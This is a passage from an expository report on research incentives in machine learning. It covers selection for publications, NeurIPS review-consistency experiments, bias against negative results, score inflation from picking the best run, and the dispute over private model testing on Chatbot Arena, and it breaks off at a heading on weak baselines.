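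In research, accepted papers and benchmark gains correspond to punctuality, and the hours spent looking for flaws in a method correspond to quality. The analogy is imperfect because many scientists care about being right even when it isn't rewarded. The model's prediction also changes when work on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measurable task then encourages both. A researcher who understands why a classifier misses melanomas is better placed to improve it, so rewards for new methods also encourage some research on failure, but only as much as the improvement requires. This may be why so many abstracts mention a limitation briefly and move on to the remedy.

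Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. By that logic, a laboratory that wants its systems tested thoroughly should hire testers on fixed salaries rather than expect the people who build new methods to do the testing between deadlines.

### A simulation of selection for publications

Incentives can change a field even if no researcher responds to them. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 honest laboratories that never adjust their methods to get ahead. Those that publish more leave more successors, which inherit their methods.

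Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. In each round, a laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). One in ten of the new hypotheses it tests is true. It detects a true hypothesis with probability W, its power, fixed at 0.8 in the main simulations, and mistakes a false one for true with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

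After each round, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most rewards from publishing founds a new laboratory, which copies its founder's effort with an occasional small random change. At the start of the simulation, every laboratory has an effort of 75. The formulas show what a laboratory gains by putting in less effort.

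| | Effort 75 (at the start) | Effort 1 (the minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beginning a study in a round | 62.5% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Share of studies with a positive result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Published papers per 100 rounds | 8 | 68 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

In a simulation, a careless laboratory published almost nine times as much as a careful one. Over the course of a million rounds, effort fell and most published findings ended up false, even though no laboratory cheated.

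Smaldino and McElreath then added replication. Laboratories could publish every replication for half the reward of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. The penalty lowered the average payoff of careless laboratories, but the few that escaped it by luck had the highest payoffs of all and founded the most successors.

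*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an attempt to rebuild the simulation from its written description, without looking at the original code. Most of the results matched, but one did not, because a programming error in the original code had made it ignore changes in each laboratory's tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies, because a replication was certain to be published and a new finding was not. As effort declined further, new positive results became easy to produce and replication fell again. The main conclusion still held. The correction also suggests that researchers would do far more replication if it were the easier way to publish, though not necessarily careful replication.

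The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but not that any real field has declined in this way. As supporting evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences. Between 1960 and 2011, the average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement, even though methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. Machine learning may differ because its experiments are often easier to repeat and its conferences publish some negative results on new questions, whereas the simulated journals publish negative results only from replications. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a related model by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best by pursuing novel results with small studies that have only 10% to 40% power.

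Smaldino and McElreath consider their conclusion to hold under less extreme conditions than those they simulated. They require only that either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort lets a laboratory produce more. The second is probably true of machine learning, where a team that skips the extra checks can make an earlier deadline. Such selection would disadvantage careful failure studies in both ways, since they take more effort and often end in a negative result.

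### Failure papers that won acclaim

Researchers do sometimes honor work about failures. One example is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which mainly shows that two standard explanations for the success of neural networks do not work. A large network often has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so it could memorize the examples, yet many such networks do well on images they were not trained on. Researchers had attributed this either to limits on what a network's design can represent or to regularization, a set of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

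Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labeled "truck" and there was no pattern to learn. A network called Inception still matched 100% of the training pictures to their random labels, but it scored 9.8% on new pictures, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels and no regularization, the same network scored 100% on the training pictures and 85.8% on new ones. The network can memorize random labels, so limited capacity can't explain its success on new pictures. Regularization can't be the main explanation either, since it raised the score on new pictures only from 85.8% to about 89%.

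They supported the experiments with a proof that, for any n examples each described by d numbers, a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels. They could not fully replace the explanations they rejected, but they suggested that the training procedure itself acts as a hidden form of regularization.

Reviewers gave *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* scores of 10, 9 and 10, and a meta-reviewer called it "definitely groundbreaking", according to Hartford's slides on the paper. danieltakeshi (2017) reports in a blog post that it won one of three best paper awards at ICLR 2017 and drew more comments than any other submission. Nearly ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the paper's random-label experiment as a puzzle to explain.

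Other failure papers have done just as well. The 1994 analysis of fading signals in recurrent networks led to the long short-term memory network, which was designed to avoid the problem. Karl and colleagues also point to adversarial examples, which Szegedy and others described in 2014. These are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet a network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version. The discovery gave rise to a research community. NeurIPS (2026), in *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, names the paper by Zhang and colleagues as a model negative result, alongside a proof by Kleinberg and others that a risk score cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once.

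Each of these failures affected a whole class of systems, came as a surprise, and gave other researchers something new to work on. A study showing that one mole classifier misses melanomas in phone photos might be just as careful but have none of these qualities.

Under the official NeurIPS criteria, a negative result must contradict a common belief, which ordinary method papers don't have to do. NeurIPS gives the example of finding that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary. This finding is rigorous, clear and important, but it fails the test because readers would expect it. A method paper can count as original if it combines existing techniques in a new way and explains the reasons for combining them.

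There is a reasonable case for this double standard. If nine out of ten new ideas fail, learning that one more has failed provides about 0.15 bits of information, while learning that one has succeeded provides 3.3. When a method is one that everyone trusts, failure is unexpected and therefore more informative than success. This may explain why the field is, in Karl and colleagues' view, more receptive to negative results about existing methods.

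But surprise is a poor measure of how useful a result is to someone who has to rely on a system. A hospital needs to know whether this year's classifier still depends on rulers, even if everyone expects it to. Surprising results are also more likely to be false, as Smaldino and McElreath note, so requiring surprise makes careful checking more necessary.

The acclaimed papers are weak evidence about reviewing in general because they are known for having succeeded. Nobody has counted the equally surprising failure studies that reviewers rejected, or compared acceptance rates for routine failure studies and routine method papers. The evidence fits the view that researchers reward studies of striking failures and undervalue studies of routine ones, but it comes mostly from written criteria and famous cases.

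### Whether AI tools change the calculation

AI systems can now carry out experiments and write papers, which changes how much work every project takes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model authors who choose between safe papers designed for acceptance and exploratory research whose value is harder to recognize. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the benefit, minus the work required. To use some more invented numbers, suppose an acceptance is worth ten months of work, and careful reviewers accept 30% of exploratory papers and 20% of safe ones. The expected benefit is then three months for an exploratory paper and two for a safe one. If the exploratory paper takes two months longer to produce, the safe paper is still the better choice, and AI tools that reduce the work of producing safe papers widen the gap.

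In Liu and colleagues' model, reviewers also choose between assessing papers carefully and judging them quickly by surface signs of quality. Quick judgments become more tempting when there are many papers that take little effort to write, and they favor safe papers. Under some conditions the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with exploratory research and careful reviewing, and one with neither. In the second state, individuals have little reason to change on their own, because an author who explores still meets hurried reviewers and a reviewer who takes more care does extra work for little reward. Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers and do not claim to forecast what will happen to any conference. Exploratory research includes more than failure studies, but reviewers who rely on surface signs can easily undervalue a careful failure study too.

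Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, is more hopeful. Lee argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished made sense when finding a report of a failure took more effort than repeating the experiment. A language model can search thousands of such reports in moments, so they are now worth publishing. They could also serve as training data. Models that learn from a literature full of successes may overestimate how often experiments work, and Lee cites a 2025 study in which records of failed chemical reactions improved a model's predictions. AI reviewers might also judge papers better if they had more examples of failure to learn from.

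Much of this is untested. Lee proposes having models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from their starting information, with and without records of related failures, but has not run the experiment. Lee also warns that uncurated failure reports could be worse than none. A useful archive would have to separate sound experiments that found nothing from flawed ones, and from cases where nobody can tell.

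Even if Lee is right, most of the benefit goes to people other than the author of the failure report. AI tools that halved the time for every project would not change the method paper's advantage in the invented example. Tools that helped researchers find their own mistakes faster would reduce it. If both projects took four months, the advantage would fall from about 2.2 to 1.5, and the rest would come entirely from the failure report's lower chance of acceptance. Lee accepts that the pressure on researchers will stay the same unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for publishing failures.

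## How conference reviewers select papers

In the hypothetical comparison of two projects, a method paper had a 25% chance of acceptance in each round and a failure study had a 15% chance. If the two papers are equally good, such a gap would mean that reviewers mark failure studies down. Luck alone would not produce it, because luck helps and hurts every kind of paper. NeurIPS has twice measured how much luck affects its reviewing, but the experiments on whether reviewers dislike negative findings come from medicine and psychology.

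### The 2014 experiment

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did. Four papers dropped out before a decision. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives the results for the other 166.

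| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. They disagreed more often about accepted papers, because most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of those (49%). Committee 2 accepted 44, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of those (50%). If NeurIPS had repeated the review with different reviewers, about half the accepted papers would have been different.

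If each committee had chosen a quarter of the papers by lottery, the two would have disagreed on 37.5% of them and both accepted about 10. The real committees both accepted 22, so they agreed much more than a lottery would have. The sample was small, and Lawrence estimates that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a second round of reviewing. The level of disagreement was not far from what the organizers had predicted before reviewing began, which was 25% for Cortes and 20% for Lawrence.

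The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, two sets of scores with that correlation share about half of the papers in their top quarter. A second committee could therefore replace about half of a conference's program even if nobody reviewed at random.

To find the source of the disagreement, Lawrence split each score into the quality all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's general generosity or strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Shared quality accounted for about 46% of the variation, generosity for 9% and personal opinion for 46%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) therefore describes half of the variation as subjective.

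The subjective share may be higher than Lawrence estimated. With three reviewers on each committee, his estimates imply a correlation of about 0.72 between the two committees' average scores, well above the 0.54 observed. A likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and moved their scores closer together, which would inflate the model's estimate of shared quality.

### The 2021 repeat

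By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. That year's program chairs tested the complaint and described the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own committee of reviewers, an area chair and a senior area chair, none of whom knew about the experiment. The authors knew, and the chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews independently. A duplicated paper was accepted if either committee recommended it, unless the chairs concluded that it had a fatal flaw.

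The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reviews went out. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and random selection at that rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Reviewing was about as inconsistent in 2021 as in 2014, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that the conference's growth had made reviewing less consistent.

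A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, lower than the 25% that the earlier arithmetic assumed for each new submission. At least one committee accepted 34% of the duplicated papers. If the committees had decided independently, each accepting 22.7%, that figure would have been 40%. Authors who revise a paper between submissions may do better.

The chairs also estimated what would happen if NeurIPS accepted fewer or more papers. They could do this because some accepted papers are selected for a talk as well as a poster, and because area chairs mark decisions that could easily go the other way.

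| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would turn down | Same share under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks, and only three papers were on both lists. A more selective conference would therefore be more arbitrary. Accepting more papers would help little, because two random selections also overlap more when each includes more papers. The actual decisions and the most generous acceptance rule both improve on random selection by about 35%.

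Afterward the chairs showed the area chairs of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the area chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the area chair thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution was worth, and others arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. If borderline decisions count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions.

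One flaw in the experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement between the two committees. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score, so the other committee never saw a response to its reviews.

Reviewers agreed even less about which papers raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags weren't random, but a paper's possible harms could easily go unexamined depending on which reviewers were assigned to it.

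### Scores and later citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 submissions had been cited. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more. Lawrence looked again in 2024 and described the same pattern.

The finding about accepted papers is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within such a narrow range. Citations also measure attention, not just quality. But the finding fits a broader pattern. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed experiments on peer review from many fields and found the evidence consistent with reviewers being more reliable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones.

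Many of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were later published. Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Of these, 427 had been published, a third of all rejections, including 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. The remaining 253 were online without a publication venue.

### What luck does to a failure study

Neither NeurIPS experiment compared papers with negative findings to other papers, so they can't show a bias against failure studies. They do show how inconsistent reviewing would be even without such a bias. Lawrence considers this inconsistency far less harmful than reviewing that is consistently wrong. A good failure study rejected through bad luck has a reasonable chance at the next conference, but if reviewers everywhere dislike negative findings, it will meet the same resistance there.

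Luck still affects which projects researchers choose. When decisions depend heavily on who reviews a paper, extra care does less to improve its chances, and researchers gain more from submitting more papers. Suppose a student has 18 months before applying for jobs. Using the times from the earlier example, the student could finish three method papers at six months each or two failure studies at nine. If reviewers have no bias and each paper gets one submission with a 25% chance of acceptance, the student has a 42% chance of having no accepted papers after writing method papers, and a 56% chance after writing failure studies.

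Reviewers can also disagree for reasons other than luck. Boudreau points out that experts with different training notice different things in the same paper, especially in new areas of research. A study of how mole classifiers fail might impress a reviewer who works with hospitals and bore one who designs network architectures. If most reviewers at a conference build new methods, their shared tastes could put failure studies at a disadvantage even if each judges honestly.

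### Experiments with positive and negative results

The cleanest way to test for a bias is to give reviewers the same manuscript with different results. The best-known medical experiment of this kind is by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and others, and the European Association of Science Editors summarizes it in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). The researchers invented a clinical trial and wrote two versions of the paper, which differed in whether the treatment made a difference. Two orthopedic journals sent each reviewer one version at random, and 210 reviewers returned a review.

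Of the reviewers who read the positive version, in which the treatment worked, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the version with no difference. They also rated the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both. The researchers had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.85 in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. Reviewers evidently read the negative results more suspiciously. That is not necessarily bad for science, since careful reviewers should catch errors, but they should have read the positive version just as carefully.

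An older psychology experiment tested how reviewers react to findings that contradict their own views. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) approached 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviorist methods, such as rewarding children for schoolwork. Critics of these methods argued that rewards could destroy a child's natural interest in a task. Mahoney made up a study of the question and swapped the graph's labels in some copies, so some reviewers saw rewards increase interest and others saw them reduce it.

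On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviorism and 2.4 when they did not. Their publication recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, about the same as those who saw results they liked. The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake about the number of children in the study. Of the reviewers whose version supported behaviorism, 25% pointed it out, compared with 71% of those whose version did not. Each group had at most 15 reviewers, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

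"Negative" means different things in these two experiments. Emerson and colleagues' negative version reported no difference, so it resembles a paper on a new machine learning method that brings no improvement. In Mahoney's, rewards had an unwelcome effect, which is closer to a refutation, or to a study showing that a respected method is worse than its users believe.

More recent experiments have found smaller effects. Elson, Huff and Utz, in *Metascience on Peer Review*, added an invented abstract to the real submissions to a psychology conference they organized. Half the reviewers saw a version with a statistically significant result, and the other half saw one with a nonsignificant result. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the 127 reviewers scored the significant version about one point higher out of ten, a difference that was itself barely significant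 (p = 0.039). Elson and colleagues thought the bias was too small to have much effect on acceptance at their conference. They also found no difference between scores for abstracts presented as original studies and those presented as replications.

In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) found no preference for significant results. They asked 687 academics and 113 students to rate the quality of an abstract. Academics who believed it came from a submitted article rated it 3.55 out of 7 on average when it reported a significant result and 3.54 when it did not. They might have given results more weight if they had been deciding whether to publish the article. Augusteijn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Atkinson and others in which reviewers were three times as likely to reject a manuscript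 without a significant result. Many of the reviewers who rejected it blamed the study's design, which was identical in every version.

The experiments make some bias against negative results likely, but its size varies. Experiments with full manuscripts found large effects, while those with abstracts found small ones. The experiments with abstracts are also more recent, and psychologists may have become more alert to the problem. Elson and colleagues' reviewers belonged to a group with a strong interest in open science.

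None of these experiments tested machine learning reviewers. An equivalent test would send some reviewers the mole team's paper with a score of 90.4% and others the same paper with 90.0%, the same score as the old method. Detecting a drop in acceptance from 25% to 15% would take about 250 decisions on each version. NeurIPS sent more papers than that to two separate committees in 2021, so a large enough test is feasible. It would be harder to persuade a conference to let its overworked reviewers spend time on invented results.

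Even a small bias against negative results could matter at a selective conference. By Lawrence's estimates, papers' average scores from three reviews at NeurIPS 2014 had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Suppose that a negative result lowers a paper's average score by half a point, and that the conference accepts the top quarter of papers. If scores follow a bell curve, the paper's chance of acceptance falls from 25% to about 15%, the same gap as in the invented example. Nobody could spot this penalty in a single set of reviews, because two reviewers of the same paper differed by about 1.4 points on average.

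Some of the shortage of negative results arises before reviewers see anything. *The role of results in deciding to publish* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023) surveyed authors, who reported being more likely to write up and submit significant findings. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined submissions to a journal and found that results already clustered around the significance threshold at submission. Reviewers favored significant results, but editors were more likely to reject papers whose results had barely reached significance, and peer review as a whole changed the distribution little. If machine learning is similar, fairer reviewing would help only the failure studies that researchers had chosen to finish.

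### Authors' accounts of rejection

Some researchers who say that conferences reject critical work, including Karl and colleagues, have had their own papers rejected. They have read the reviews, so their accounts are worth taking seriously as testimony. If a reviewer wrote that a paper needed to beat the state of the art, that is direct evidence of the standard the reviewer applied.

Researchers' accounts of having failure studies rejected cannot show how common the problem is. Researchers who propose new methods also get reviews complaining about weak results, and people seldom write essays about failure studies that were accepted without trouble. Authors also tend to overestimate their own chances. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, while the actual rate was about 26%. Authors with one accepted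 and one rejected paper thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. This doesn't prove those authors wrong, since co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed with one another just as often.

With expectations that high, most rejections will come as a surprise, and an author whose paper criticizes a popular method can easily blame the rejection on that criticism. This explanation may sometimes be correct. But in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues), the chairs warn that a rejection may reveal more about the review process than about the paper. A more convincing test would match every failure study submitted to a conference with a method paper of similar quality and compare the outcomes. Only the conferences have the records needed to do this.

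### More submissions and AI-written papers

By the time NeurIPS repeated its experiment in 2021, it had recruited more than 8,000 reviewers to keep up with its growth. Recruitment has since fallen behind. At ICLR, the number of papers per reviewer rose by about 42% between 2025 and 2026, according to the conference's official figures. The 2021 finding that growth had done no harm may therefore no longer hold.

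Organizers who are short of reviewers can give each reviewer more papers or each paper fewer reviewers. Lawrence ran a simulation that assumes half of every score is subjective. In it, two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers agree on about 64% of their choices with three reviewers per paper, 58% with two, and 48% with one. The real committees in 2014 agreed less often than the simulation predicts, but it clearly shows agreement falling as reviewers are removed. Giving each reviewer more papers may have much the same effect if they read each one less carefully.

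AI tools add to the number of papers and make the weak ones harder to recognize. Clumsy writing used to be a rough sign of careless work, but a language model can now fix it quickly. Some signs remain, such as the invented references that ICLR's organizers caught in 2026, which are a typical language model error and easy to check. A badly run experiment is harder to spot when a language model has described it in good prose.

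Reviewers often miss errors even in short texts. Augusteijn and colleagues gave 393 of their participants an abstract containing an impossible statistic, and only three pointed it out. If weak papers come to look more sound, peer review will get worse at filtering them out, which is what it seems to do best. This could hurt failure studies more than most papers, because they are harder to check quickly.

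Reviewers also use AI. A language model can check references and recalculate statistics faster than a person can, which would help careful papers. But when judging a paper's importance, a model that has learned from past reviews may reproduce their preferences, including any dislike of negative results. If thousands of reviewers consult the same few models, errors that used to vary between reviewers could become consistent.

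STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with stricter rules for its 2027 edition. Each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says it introduced the rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee calls the rules experimental. Submissions still rose, from about 800 for the two previous editions to 1,665 on the conference's public list in November 2026.

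A video makes it harder to submit work that no author understands, and naming authors publicly puts their reputations at stake. Similar rules in machine learning would have mixed effects on failure studies. A limit of five papers would restrain people who produce them in bulk, but would not affect a student choosing between two method papers a year and one failure study. Named submissions could also discourage criticism, because a junior researcher who refutes a well-known method might have its inventor as a reviewer.

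## Leaderboards, weak baselines and unreported negative results

Researchers decide which experiments to report and which rival methods to test before reviewers see a paper. Competition for a high score influences both decisions. Researchers benefit from trying many versions of their own method and reporting the best, and they have little reason to strengthen the method they hope to beat. These incentives can make the published record too favorable even if nobody cheats.

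### How picking the best result inflates a score

Suppose the mole team trains ten versions of its classifier that differ only in minor settings. In the long run, each would sort 90.0% of photographs correctly, the same as the old method. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, each score will differ from 90.0% by chance, with a standard error (σ) of 0.3 points. If the team reports only the highest score, it will probably report an improvement that does not exist.

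The size of this false improvement depends on the number of versions. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better of two scores is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the true value.

| Versions tested | Expected gain from reporting the best | Gain for the mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.17 points |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.35 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.46 points |
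| 27 | 2.00σ | 0.60 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.67 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra tries. With only seven versions, the team could expect to gain 0.4 points, which is the whole improvement it reported.

Real versions of a system are not independent, because they often get the same photographs wrong. If the errors of every pair of versions have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, the best of 27 versions has an expected gain of 1.4σ instead of 2σ. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related language models need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely related they are.

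It is easy to misjudge how closely related they are. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small language model that mostly got the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.90 across all questions. Their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, and the smaller one, a set of 1,319 math problems on which the variants differed more, produced 91% of the chance variation. (When Yang and Chen assumed that chance affected whole subjects in the larger benchmark rather than single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.)

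Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Even assuming no hidden testing, the gap between neighboring models from different developers was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better in 391 of 394 comparisons. If each developer had secretly picked the best of 27 variants, only one or two of the other three gaps would still be large enough in the scenarios they tried, depending on how closely related the variants were.

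Testing on new data corrects this kind of error. The mole team's winning version has no lasting advantage, so its expected score on a new set of photographs is back to 90.0%. Much of the best-known dispute about leaderboards is about whether new data arrive quickly enough.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a model of quality a beats one of quality b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

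Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed two million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several versions of an unreleased model privately and publish only the best score. In a sample of contests from early 2025, they identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Including the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

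To see what a company could gain from multiple submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. Companies can learn from this data what Arena's users ask for and like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, though it officially listed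 only 47 as retired.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting few votes. They disclose this in the paper.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators disputed most of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The most important disagreement is about how much private testing raises a score. From their simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The operators replied that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

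The selection calculation supports the operators' claim about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are well established, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants would then gain about 14 points by luck, and the best of 27 about 13.

But even 11 points can matter near the top. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th in 58% of votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, 11 points would be worth nearly four places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) also found that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest.

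In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators distinguish luck from quality, arguing that if a company's variants really differ in quality, finding the best one is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair reply to the simulations, but the variant that wins the most votes may not be the best at anything else. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. The operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly downloadable version separately (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

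The operators pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. This is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about ten points, so choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies would add about six points on average.

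The operators denied favoring large companies. They wrote that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. They also denied having an unstated policy, saying their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply they promised to "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the rules had not been clear. Even with equal access, a company with 27 variants benefits far more than a university with one.

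Some other disagreements are about definitions. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree if both groups count as open. The operators were right that a higher win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model, is not the same as a higher Arena score. They also confirmed that the site shows the best models more often, which they said improves the experience for users.

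### What Arena changed

LMArena (2025) published a new policy on 27 May. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would label its model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 votes after release. The operators also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, to release all votes behind the leaderboard.

By April 2026 the label, now "preliminary", applied to any score based on votes from before a model's release, regardless of how many variants the company had tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a company that wants a score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. Under both this policy and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants and see the results privately.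 In both versions, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", less than its operators had offered in 2025.

Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time, but the site did neither. They repeated their four main findings in their slides for NeurIPS 2025.

Hays and colleagues agree with the leaderboard's operators that fresh votes remove the advantage of private testing, as long as the private votes no longer count. If the private votes still count, a model that gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 private votes would keep about 7 of those points after 2,000 fresh votes.

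Even with fresh votes, a company can publicly release several near-identical models, each with its own chance of a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose at least seven places when their maker added a single copy. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its maker ranked above it. Because the company cannot know which copy will be lucky, it gains almost nothing by adding one. ICML uses a similar idea when it asks authors to rank their own papers.

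None of this makes the rejected variants public. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside about 400 public ones. Comparing the best and worst of Meta's 27 variants might show which changes to a model make its answers worse, but outsiders cannot do this.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

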